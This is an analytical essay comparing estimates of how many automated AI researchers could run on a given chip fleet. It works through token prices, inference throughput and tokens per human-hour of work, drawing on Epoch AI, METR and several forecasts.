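Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the largest closed models. It scores 152 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, about the same as GPT-5 and 8 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot charges close to its cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs about 3.75 times as much to produce, and the figures per A100-equivalent fall to about 210, 63 and 5 tokens a second (own arithmetic). The footnote's 9 is at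 the low end of this range, between the values for 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input.

Epoch AI's older estimate provides another check. It was that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 145 tokens a second per A100-equivalent (own arithmetic) and inside the range. The estimate combines chip counts with the number of messages people send to ChatGPT, so it does not depend on Epoch's model of Kimi.

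The choice between the rows matters more than the size of the model, and it depends on how automated researchers would work. Epoch cites data showing that the average request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, but long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. Situational Awareness describes researchers who keep an entire codebase "in context", which means that the model refers to all of it for each token. Running a model this way takes the most chip time per token. Keeping the whole codebase in context would make the automated researchers better than people, but it would also reduce their number unless they learned to read selectively, as people do.

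Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If that gap persists, the number of tokens per A100-equivalent will keep growing about 1.8-fold a year for a given model (own arithmetic). A company could use that gain to run more copies or a larger model.

### Did the price stay flat?

Aschenbrenner argued that the price would stay flat because better algorithms would offset the growth of the models. Under the Chinchilla laws, a model's size rises with the square root of its training computation, but the same square root applies to the savings from algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with a hundredth of the training computation, and the company still divides that computation in the best way, the model is ten times smaller and learns from ten times less text. Running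 it then costs a tenth as much, while Aschenbrenner's argument requires a hundredth. The scaling law therefore implies that, if nothing else changes, only half of the algorithmic gains, measured in orders of magnitude, carry over to running the model, so a case that assumes this is less pessimistic than it may look.

For the price to stay flat, the savings must come from elsewhere, and Kimi K2.6 uses several. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so only 32 billion of its trillion weights are used to process each token. It also stores its weights at half a byte each and compresses its KV cache. Speculative decoding adds further savings. Aschenbrenner expected savings of this kind when he wrote that some improvements help only with running a model.

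Companies can also depart from the Chinchilla laws, which minimize the computation used to train a model and ignore the computation used to run it. A company that plans to run a model on millions of chips can train a smaller one on much more text than the laws recommend, which is called overtraining, or train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that ten times more computation in training can cut the computation needed to run a model about tenfold, though only over a few orders of magnitude. There are signs that companies do this. According to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum thread, the best use of 100,000 H100s for training would be a model with about one trillion *active* weights, those used to process a given token. Epoch guesses that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion.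 This supports Aschenbrenner, since a company about to run automated researchers on half its fleet would have a strong reason to overtrain.

The list prices of leading models since 2023 are as follows.

| Model | Release | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $10–15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | $25 |
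| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $30 |

The prices of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 are calculated from ratios that Epoch AI gives. GPT-5.5 costs the same as GPT-4 Turbo did two and a half years earlier, so the assumption holds if only those two dates are compared. It did not hold in between, when OpenAI's price fell to a third and then tripled within eight months. Repeating the footnote's calculation with GPT-5's price would have given three times as many researchers.

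Epoch estimates that training computation for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, the scaling law implies that GPT-5.5 would be about six times larger than GPT-4 Turbo. Chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, which nearly halves the cost of running the larger model. Without other savings, GPT-5.5 should have cost almost $100 per million tokens (own arithmetic). The price instead stayed at $30, so other improvements saved a factor of about three, or OpenAI made a smaller model than the scaling law implies, or it accepted a lower profit. The price alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

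### Why a price is a poor measure of cost

The tripling in price between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 shows the problem. GPT-5.5 may be a much larger model, in which case the same chips produce fewer tokens and can run fewer automated researchers. But OpenAI may also have raised its profit because customers were competing for scarce computing power. A higher profit would not reduce the number of tokens or researchers, since a company does not pay itself a profit when it runs its own models.

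The price of output also leaves out most of what an agent costs. Epoch mentions reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. If an agent uses 25 input tokens for every output token, and most of the input is billed at the lower price for text the chips have already processed, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. That is $60 per million, twice the footnote's price, even though Anthropic's list price for output was close to the footnote's. The same $300 buys 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, at $12 per million instead of $4 (own arithmetic).

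The largest discrepancy is between Epoch's own figures. Epoch's throughput model predicts that one rack produces 400,000 tokens a second with short inputs, or 1.44 billion an hour. At Moonshot's price of $4 per million, those tokens would sell for about $5,800, before any charge for input. The rack contains about 540 A100-equivalents, which cost $540 an hour at Aschenbrenner's rate and about half that at the rate OpenAI seems to pay (own arithmetic). If Epoch is right that Moonshot charges little more than its costs, Moonshot's chips must produce less than a tenth of the tokens the model predicts.

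Idle time probably accounts for much of the gap. In its older estimate, Epoch assumed that chips serving customers reach only 5 to 30% of their peak speed, based partly on two earlier models. Companies keep spare capacity for busy hours, and when batches are small, each loading of the weights serves fewer requests. The rest of the gap could come from longer inputs or from errors in extrapolating test runs to full racks.

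A research fleet would have less of this waste, because its operator could queue work, fill every batch and run the chips through the night. Its output should be closer to Epoch's throughput model than to the estimate from price. With GPT-5.5's price and 48 cents per chip-hour, the footnote's method now gives only about 4 tokens a second per A100-equivalent, less than half of its 2024 result. The hardware estimate for a model of that size, with 25,000 tokens of input, is about 63 tokens a second (own arithmetic). The two methods therefore give headcounts that differ by a factor of fourteen, before any uncertainty about how many tokens an hour of research takes.

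## How many tokens equal an hour of human research

The last input to the headcount is the number of tokens in an hour of human work, which can't be looked up in a chip specification or price list. Aschenbrenner uses 6,000, based on an internal monologue of 100 tokens a minute. Others have estimated the speed of thought differently, and it is now possible to give an AI a task that takes a person an hour and count the tokens it uses. Those counts are far above 6,000, but how far depends on whether they include the text the model reads or only the text it writes.

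### The speed of thought

A hundred tokens a minute is 75 words a minute, which is faster than most people type and about half as fast as they talk. In an hour, typing at 40 words a minute produces about 3,200 tokens, talking at 150 produces 12,000, and reading at 300 takes in 24,000 (own arithmetic, from typical speeds).

To estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, Epoch AI assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, which is about 30,000 tokens an hour, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. It chose thinking speed over speaking or writing speed because people think much more than they say or write. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used 10 tokens a second, or 36,000 an hour, to estimate how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. In an interview he gave 10 words a second as the writing speed of each copy, so his figure may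 describe the model's speed more than a person's.

All these numbers leave out a large part of research. Typing speed measures only what a researcher writes down, which may be two lines after an hour of debugging. Reading speed measures only what she takes in. Inner speech is closer to reasoning, but it is heavily abbreviated. A researcher who thinks "no, learning rate" has used three words for a judgment that would take a paragraph to explain. She may also recognise the shape of a curve, or sense that a result is too good to be true, without using any words.

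A model also does some work without words, since it does billions of calculations for each token. The amount per token is fixed, though, so a model that needs more calculation has to write more tokens. It may therefore have to write out steps that a person skips, in which case an hour of human research would equal more tokens than any estimate from inner speech. But Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

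Another approach treats the brain as a computer. Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, concluded in a 2020 report that 10^15 calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. An hour at that rate is 3.6 × 10^18 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion calculations per token, so an hour of brain time equals 6 to 36 million tokens (own arithmetic).

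This estimate covers wordless thought, but it also covers vision, balance and everything else the brain does while a researcher works. It also assumes that a model and a brain do equally good work with the same amount of computation, which there is no reason to expect. The methods Carlsmith reviewed mostly gave values between 10^13 and 10^17, which would put an hour of brain time anywhere from 60,000 to 3.6 billion tokens (own arithmetic).

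| What the estimate measures | Tokens per human-hour | Compared with 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 40 words a minute | 3,200 | 0.5 times |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 6,000 | 1 |
| Talking, 150 words a minute | 12,000 | 2 times |
| Reading, 300 words a minute | 24,000 | 4 times |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 30,000 | 5 times |
| 10 tokens a second (Davidson) | 36,000 | 6 times |
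| Brain computation, 10^15 a second | 6 to 36 million | 1,000 to 6,000 times |

Excluding the brain estimate, Aschenbrenner's figure is at the low end, and the others are at most six times higher. If human thinking speed were the only uncertainty, "accurate to an order of magnitude" would be a fair description.

### Tokens for an hour-long task

The more direct method compares people and AI on the same work, without assumptions about how people think. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same software tasks, so it knows roughly how long each task takes a person. Epoch AI used this work to estimate that GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. That is about 17 to 170 times Aschenbrenner's figure of 6,000. The count covers all the tokens the model uses to reach an answer, including those for false starts and checks.

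It isn't clear whether the count also includes input tokens. Epoch treats all the tokens as output: it multiplies them by GPT-5's output price of $10 per million to get a cost of $1 to $10 per task, and compares them with the tokens that OpenAI's models generate. But METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, suggests that METR's token budgets include input. METR gave this model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then. It explains that its agent used more tokens per action because OpenAI's interface offered no way to request several alternative replies at once. Requesting each alternative separately means sending the same text again every time, which adds input but no output.

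Agents read far more than they write, so counting input tokens makes a large difference. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures from the paper on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Agents used an average of about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run, or 3.6 million read and 62,000 written per hour. If the same ratio held for GPT-5, it would have written only 1,700 to 17,000 of the 100,000 to 1 million tokens in Epoch's estimate, and Aschenbrenner's 6,000 would be well within that range (own arithmetic).

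Other kinds of work have a very different ratio. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured software projects in which several agents work together and found that 54% of the tokens were input, 24% output and 22% reasoning. With that split, Epoch's estimate would include 46,000 to 460,000 written tokens (output plus reasoning), 8 to 77 times Aschenbrenner's figure (own arithmetic). It is impossible to say which is closer without knowing what METR counted.

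Agents read so much because they reread the history of the task in every round, then take an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and add the result to the history. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the agent has read about 5 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the reading (own arithmetic). An agent on a long task therefore uses more tokens per hour of human work than one on a short task, unless it shortens its history along the way.

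### Counting input at its cost

A reasonable way to count tokens is to weight each one by its price. Counting input tokens the same as output tokens overstates the work, since much of the input is cached, and ignoring input tokens understates it.

The programmer Simon Willison published the figures for a small job in which GPT-5 adapted a demonstration program to load a language model from his computer. The agent used 169,818 new input tokens, 1,176,320 cached input tokens and 17,112 output tokens. He put the cost at 54 cents, based on GPT-5's prices of $1.25, $0.125 and $10 per million tokens, respectively. Output tokens were about 1% of the total but about a third of the cost.

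At the same prices, the eight-hour RE-Bench run would cost about $13, or $1.60 an hour, if 87% of its input were cached, as in Willison's job. That hourly cost would buy 160,000 output tokens, which is about 26 times Aschenbrenner's figure (own arithmetic) and within Epoch's range of 100,000 to 1 million.

This is probably the fairest single number that these measurements allow, but the RE-Bench agents didn't necessarily do as much in their eight hours as an expert would. Newer models may also need fewer tokens than these early agents for the same result. Each run in the paper actually cost $123, or about $15 an hour, because prices were higher and the agents made little use of caching. METR paid its human experts an average of $1,855 for the same tasks.

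Evidence from 2026 on real work gives a similar total. SemiAnalysis published examples of analysts' work with Claude Opus 4.7, such as building financial models, which roughly imply 7 to 30 million tokens for eight hours of human work. Nearly all of that is cached input, and the cost is about $1 per million tokens. An hour of human work then takes about 1 to 4 million tokens and costs $1 to $4 (own arithmetic). But analysts choose tasks that the model does well, and a research company would have to give its AI the hard ones too.

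METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used its token budget productively but gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. It had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours 40 minutes. Dividing 5 million tokens by that time gives about 2 million tokens per human-hour, including input tokens (own arithmetic). METR warns that differences between interfaces and agent software make comparisons of token use between models misleading. The estimate is useful mainly because it has the same order of magnitude as the others.

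These token counts are per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average to finish a task, even if identifying the failures takes no effort. Aschenbrenner's 6,000 tokens include no allowance for failure, but human researchers often fail too, and their hours include work that leads nowhere.

### Why the number keeps moving

If tokens per human-hour were stable, tasks that take people longer would reliably take models more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for which professional developers estimated the repair time. Eight models attempted each bug four times.

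Problems rated as taking people longer tended to use more tokens, but the relationship was weak. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

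Token use also depends on the model and on chance. On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the real totals.

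Much of this token use achieves nothing. Bai and colleagues found that the success rate was highest at a moderate cost and then levelled off. The expensive attempts involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, with a difference of about 2 million for Kimi K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5. A model that could recognise a hopeless task and stop would save a lot of tokens without losing any results.

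That supports Aschenbrenner, since it means today's counts include waste that better models could avoid. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved more SWE-bench problems than its predecessor at the same reasoning setting while using 30% fewer thinking tokens.

However, cutting tokens does not always cut costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38% of the text that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose by almost 7% because the agent took extra rounds to look for what was missing. The paper also cites a comparison in which the same model built the same features with different agent software, and the cost per feature varied about 2.5-fold. The number of tokens therefore depends on the software as well as the model and the task, and anyone estimating it for automated researchers that don't exist yet has to guess all three.

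### Longer reasoning

Test-time compute is computation used to let a model reason longer before it answers. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or try several solutions and keep the best. Using more tokens in this way often lets it solve problems it would otherwise fail, so the number of tokens equal to an hour of human research depends partly on how good the work has to be.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) uses a METR chart to estimate the price of that improvement. The chart plots the length of task each model can complete against the money spent on each attempt. Ord divides this cost by the time a human would need for the task, which gives the AI's cost per hour of human work. Like METR, he counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time.

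As spending rises, a model's cost per human-hour first falls to a minimum, which Ord calls its sweet spot. After that, each extra dollar buys less, until more spending adds almost nothing. At their sweet spots, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents per human-hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limits of what they could do, Grok 4 cost $13 per human-hour and o3 cost $350, almost three times as much as the human. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human-hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The shorter task therefore cost about $10 and the longer one about $240, so a task less than three times as long cost around 25 times as much (own arithmetic).

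Ord warns that METR seems to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and he suspects the prices should be several times lower. His chart also covers only a few models. Still, within each curve, the cost of having a model do an hour of human work rises steeply as the work approaches the limit of what the model can do. This pattern doesn't depend on the price level, since changing a model's price would shift its whole curve.

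The table compares the cost of a human-hour in these sources with the 18 cents implied by Aschenbrenner's footnote. Dollars are easier to compare than tokens because prices reflect the difference between input and output tokens, although they also include the seller's profit.

| Work | Cost per human-hour | Compared with 18 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot (Ord) | $0.40 | 2 times |
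| Analyst work with Claude Opus 4.7 | $1 to $4 | 5 to 20 times |
| GPT-5 on hour-long tasks (Epoch AI) | $1 to $10 | 6 to 56 times |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks (Ord) | $13 | 72 times |
| RE-Bench agents, original prices (Milkweed) | $15 | 85 times |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks (Ord) | $120 | 670 times |
| o3 at its limit (Ord) | $350 | 1,900 times |

### Does 100 tokens a minute already cover longer reasoning?

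Aschenbrenner replies that his 100 tokens a minute already allows for longer reasoning, and another passage in *Situational Awareness* helps to explain why he thought so. In it he asks what would happen if a model could use "millions of tokens" on a hard problem, and describes this as working for months instead of minutes. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes the passage as a successful prediction, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, four months later. The passage is consistent with his rate, because at 6,000 tokens an hour, a month of 40-hour weeks comes to about a million tokens (own arithmetic). In his accounting, a model that reasons a hundred times longer does a hundred times more work, so it uses more tokens per problem but the same number per human-hour.

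That answers the objection that long projects take many tokens, but not the objection that a model may need more reasoning than a person to do the same hour of work, and the measurements show that it does. In the average RE-Bench run, the agent wrote half a million tokens in eight hours. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that would be 83 hours of human thought, or about two working weeks (own arithmetic), not counting the 29 million tokens the agent read.

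There is still a case for his figure. Willison's job took 17,112 output tokens and cost 54 cents. If a programmer would have needed about three hours to do it, that is just under 6,000 tokens and 18 cents per hour of human work (own arithmetic), both of which match the footnote. So the assumption may hold for work that is well within a model's ability. Aschenbrenner could add that his automated researchers would be as good as the best people, so most research tasks would be easy for them. They would also benefit from several more years of efficiency improvements.

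But his scenario begins when a model first becomes good enough to do the job. The job is then at the limit of what the model can do, where Ord finds the highest costs. A company racing to automate research would not wait until the model could do the work cheaply. The measurements suggest that 6,000 tokens is too low by a factor of 10 to 100 for current agents on tasks they can do, and that the error could be much larger for the first system able to replace a top researcher.

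### The first expert-level AIs may be few and expensive

Earlier estimates, including Davidson's, implied that a company able to train an expert-level model could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents on the same chips. Then OpenAI announced o3, which did much better on some tests when it used far more computation. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that if companies reach expert level through longer reasoning, each of the first expert-level AIs might take a great deal of computation, and there would be far fewer of them.

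He illustrated this with a deliberately rough calculation:

1. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in 2024, or $570,000 an hour.
2. Computing capacity grows 4 to 5 times a year. Better hardware accounts for about 1.5 times of that, so spending grows about threefold a year. After three years it is 27 times higher, or about $15 million an hour.
3. A top human expert costs $300 an hour, so $15 million would pay for 50,000 of them.
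4. The first AI to match such an expert costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour, which leaves 5,000.
5. An AI can work around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, so the 5,000 do the work of 20,000 people.

Greenblatt's $15 million an hour happens to be the same as the chip budget in Aschenbrenner's footnote, so the two calculations differ only in what a researcher costs and how many hours a person works. Aschenbrenner's researcher costs 18 cents an hour and Greenblatt's costs $3,000, about 17,000 times as much (own arithmetic).

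Greenblatt assumed the tenfold cost rather than estimating it. It is almost nine times the highest cost in Ord's analysis, but the models in that analysis were doing software tasks of an hour or two, and none could have replaced a top researcher. If the first expert-level AI cost $120 an hour, as GPT-5 did on two-hour tasks, the same calculation would give 500,000 human-equivalents (own arithmetic). He warned against assuming that longer reasoning can replace training either very efficiently or hardly at all.

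He also doubted that a company would run its best AIs this way. If quantity can make up for quality, the company may get more research from a larger number of cheaper AIs that are slightly worse than top experts. The count of expert-level AIs would then understate how much research the company could do.

A commenter objected that "human-equivalents" could mislead, because an AI may be only a little better than people at deep conceptual work but many times better at running experiments in parallel. Greenblatt replied that the number is still useful as a lower bound once an AI at least matches the best people at everything, but is much harder to interpret before then. If an AI can do half of a researcher's job for almost nothing but can't do the other half, no single rate converts its work into human hours.

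How much the scarcity matters depends on how long it lasts. Greenblatt estimated that roughly a year and a half after GPT-4 finished training, GPT-4o mini was about as capable at a hundredth of the cost. That is a gain of about 20 times a year, though he admitted that he had picked a striking example. He expected faster gains once AI was speeding up research, and at 50 times a year his 20,000 would become a million after a year. When a commenter said that a three-month shortage would make little strategic difference, he agreed that it might last three months or less. He still thought it mattered, because once the cost falls, a company could run much more capable systems for the money it had spent on expert-level ones.

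If costs fell 50-fold a year, they would fall only 2.7-fold in three months, and 20,000 human-equivalents would become about 53,000 (own arithmetic). Reaching a million in that time would require a 50-fold improvement in efficiency. Ord's curves show one way this could happen. A model working near its limit can cost 10 to 100 times as much per human-hour as it does where it is most cost-efficient, so a successor that can do the same work easily could cut the cost by a similar factor at once.

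The successor would have to be much better, though. METR found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes half of the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released about three months later, the figure was about 2 hours 40 minutes. That gain was less than a fifth, and the company's researchers were still mostly human. To end the scarcity quickly, the first 20,000 automated researchers would have to achieve a much larger gain while the company still has too few of them to rely on numbers alone.

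## Rival headcount estimates and the agents now running

Several people have estimated the size of a future AI workforce, both before and after Aschenbrenner. Most of their estimates lie between a few hundred thousand and a few hundred million, well above Greenblatt's 20,000. The forecasters disagree partly about chips but more about how much AI output counts as one person, so two headcounts can differ tenfold even when both assume about the same number of tokens.

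### Reusing the chips that trained the model

When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used this argument in 2022, writing that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training takes 10^30 calculations and a copy needs 10^14 a second to keep up with a person, the same amount of computing could run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years of work. That training run would be almost 50,000 times larger than GPT-4's (own arithmetic).

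Davidson applied the same idea to GPT-4. He assumed that the model had about 500 billion weights and that its training took 3 × 10^25 calculations over 115 days, so the chips did about 3 × 10^18 calculations a second. A model does roughly two calculations per weight for each token it generates, so one token takes 10^12 calculations and the chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 300,000 copies. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

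It may seem odd that the number of copies grows with the size of the model, since a larger model costs more to run. But a larger model also needs more chips to train, and it learns from more text. In training, the chips pass every token of that text through the model, and learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one. On Davidson's assumptions, GPT-4 learned from about 10 trillion tokens. The same chips could therefore write about 30 trillion tokens in another 115 days, which is his 3 million a second (own arithmetic). The size of the model cancels out:

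tokens per second ≈ 3 × tokens of training text ÷ length of the training run

Under the Chinchilla laws, a training run with a hundred times as much computation uses ten times as much text. If the run doesn't get longer, the chips used for training can afterwards generate ten times as many tokens a second, even though each token takes ten times as much computation.

This relationship weakens when companies use training computation for something other than a larger model and more text. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the initial training on text to take only 5% of a leading company's training computation by late 2027, down from 60% in 2024. The rest would go to later stages that improve a model of the same size. Training computation would then grow while the computation needed per token would not, so the chips could run even more copies than the formula suggests.

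One of Davidson's colleagues at Open Philanthropy turned the argument into a lower bound. If human-level AI takes an enormous training run, the developer's own chips can run a great many copies. A developer that needs only a small run will have used a small share of the world's chips and can rent more. Assuming a quarter of the AI computing power of the time went to running such a system, the world could always produce at least 23 million tokens a second, far more than the number of seconds human AI researchers work in the same time. If one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thought, AI would already do more research than people do. So when AI first matches the human research effort, the average token will be worth much less than a second of human thought, and a rate like Aschenbrenner's will be too generous.

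Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started from the same premise in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Every million copies would then be equivalent to 10 to 100 million people (own arithmetic). He based the speeds on how quickly a model reads and writes a page, which assumes that a page from a model is equal to a page from a person.

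All of these estimates may be too low, because a developer could run its AI on more chips than it used for training. A company whose AI could do any computer-based job could outbid other customers for cloud computing, since the AI could use the chips to do paid work. But a government that feared theft of the model might forbid renting outside chips, and rival companies with similar AIs would compete for them.

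### The same year by five methods

The assumed amount of computation per token greatly affects headcount estimates over longer periods. Epoch AI once projected that power supply would limit the largest training run of 2030 to about 1.9 × 10^29 calculations, about 9,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Every row of the table except the fourth starts from that run, spread over 100 days. The fourth starts from a projected fleet of 102 million H100-equivalents. Every row except the third counts 6,000 tokens as an hour of human work (own arithmetic).

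| Assumption | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training computation, from GPT-3's level | 62,000 |
| Model size follows the Chinchilla laws, as Davidson assumed | 166 million |
| A person equals 10^15 calculations a second (Carlsmith's brain estimate) | 22 million |
| A chip writes 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, and the model is 100 times larger | 157 million |
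| Cost per token stays the same as GPT-4's | 49 billion |

The lowest result, 62,000, and the highest, 49 billion, differ by a factor of almost 800,000. The 62,000 follows only if companies use all their extra computation to make models larger and none to train them on more text, which nobody has proposed. The 49 billion extends Aschenbrenner's assumption of a flat cost from three years to about seven, and starts from a rough estimate that ChatGPT wrote 9 million tokens a second in 2024. It is also six times the world's population, which is a reason to doubt that efficiency gains could offset growth in model size for so long. The Chinchilla and chip results agree closely, but both assume a model roughly a hundred times larger than GPT-4, so they aren't independent.

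None of these rows accounts for a model needing more tokens than a person to do the same work. If the model needs ten times as many, the 157 million figure falls to 16 million, and if it needs 10,000 times as many, the figure falls to 16,000. At the measured 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human-hour, the figure falls to between 900,000 and 9 million (own arithmetic).

### *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over AI research. At one point, the company uses 6% of its computing power to run about 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Each automated programmer built on Agent-3 uses the equivalent of about eight copies. If the 200,000 counts individual copies, they make up about 25,000 programmers (own arithmetic).

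Dean, who wrote the scenario's supplement on computing power, calculates the number of copies from the chips' memory. He assumes a model with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes. It runs on an inference chip that doesn't exist yet, which OpenBrain designs with the help of its own AI. One chip could hold the weights and the KV caches of 440 texts of 20,000 tokens each. Generating one token for every text would move 16 terabytes from memory, which the chip could do 45 times a second, so a thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. OpenBrain runs fewer copies so that each is faster. The table shows the averages Dean expects for 2027, along with total output and human-equivalents (own arithmetic, at 6,000 tokens per human-hour).

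| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Human-equivalents | Algorithmic progress, times the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 41 million | 4 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 70 million | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 108 million | 50 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 155 million | 2,000 |

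The summary at the top of the supplement gives 1 million copies at 500 words a second by the end of 2027, but the supplement's fourth-quarter figures work out to 600,000 copies at about 320 words a second. Dean treats 10 words a second, or 48,000 tokens an hour, as human thinking speed. At that rate the human-equivalents are an eighth of those in the table, rising from about 5 million early in the year to 19 million at the end (own arithmetic).

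In the last two columns, human-equivalents increase less than fourfold over the year, while the pace of progress increases 500-fold. Nearly all of that increase has to come from better AIs, since Dean has the models go from superhuman programmers to superhuman researchers to superintelligence in the same four quarters. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the first multiplier, 4, as an uncertain best guess. It applies only to algorithms, which they think account for about half of past progress, so the overall pace roughly doubles.

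*AI 2027* also divides the chips differently from *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner gives automated researchers half the fleet, while Dean gives them 6% and gives experiments 35% by the end of the year, because more researchers would leave too little computing power for the experiments they propose. Even so, Dean's researchers produce almost twice as many tokens by late 2027 as Aschenbrenner's. Dean expects about 80 tokens a second from each A100-equivalent, compared with Aschenbrenner's 9 (own arithmetic).

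### GPT-5 worked in full

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate covers a model and a fleet that existed at the time, so it is a better test of the method than a forecast. Its figure of 19 trillion tokens a day combines an estimate based on hardware with one based on usage.

The hardware estimate starts with the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to serve customers. After allowing for idle time, Epoch estimated that they did about 10^25 calculations a day. At 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate starts with about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at an average of 4,000 tokens each, and adds a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day.

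The number of human-equivalents is the 19 trillion tokens a day divided by the tokens that one person's work takes in a day. At 6,000 tokens an hour, around the clock, one person's work takes 144,000 tokens a day, so GPT-5 already amounted to about 132 million human-equivalents in 2025. The table shows the result for other rates (own arithmetic).

| Tokens per human-hour | People working around the clock | People working eight hours a day |
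|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (Aschenbrenner) | 132 million | 396 million |
| 30,000 (human thinking speed) | 26 million | 79 million |
| 100,000 (low end for GPT-5 on METR's tasks) | 7.9 million | 24 million |
| 1 million (high end for GPT-5 on METR's tasks) | 0.8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It combined an estimate based on human thinking speed with estimates based on METR's tasks, because it did not know how much human work a GPT-5 token was worth. A digital worker works eight hours a day and a human-equivalent works 24, so the same tokens yield three times as many digital workers. Epoch's estimate is therefore 2.3 million human-equivalents, with an interval from about 130,000 to 100 million (own arithmetic).

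Most of the uncertainty is in the number of tokens that equal an hour of human work. The hardware estimate covers a tenfold range, and the usage estimate falls within it. The headcount estimate changes 167-fold between 6,000 and 1 million tokens per human-hour. Better data on OpenAI's chips would therefore do little to narrow it.

Epoch also compares its result with an estimate based on the brain. If matching a person takes 10^15 calculations a second, the 10^25 calculations that GPT-5's chips did each day could match only about 100,000 people. Epoch describes this as around 500 times fewer than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is about 70. If the brain-based estimate also assumes eight-hour days, the gap shrinks to about 20 times (own arithmetic).

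In the first row of the table, Aschenbrenner's rate converts GPT-5's output in 2025 into 132 million human-equivalents, more than he expected in 2027 from about twenty times as many chips. OpenAI plainly did not have the research capacity of 132 million people. Aschenbrenner could again reply that his rate is meant for a more capable model, but then the token count cannot support the headcount until somebody has measured the work of such a model.

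The rival estimates are easier to compare in tokens per second. The last two columns apply the same two sets of rates to every estimate, assuming round-the-clock operation (own arithmetic).

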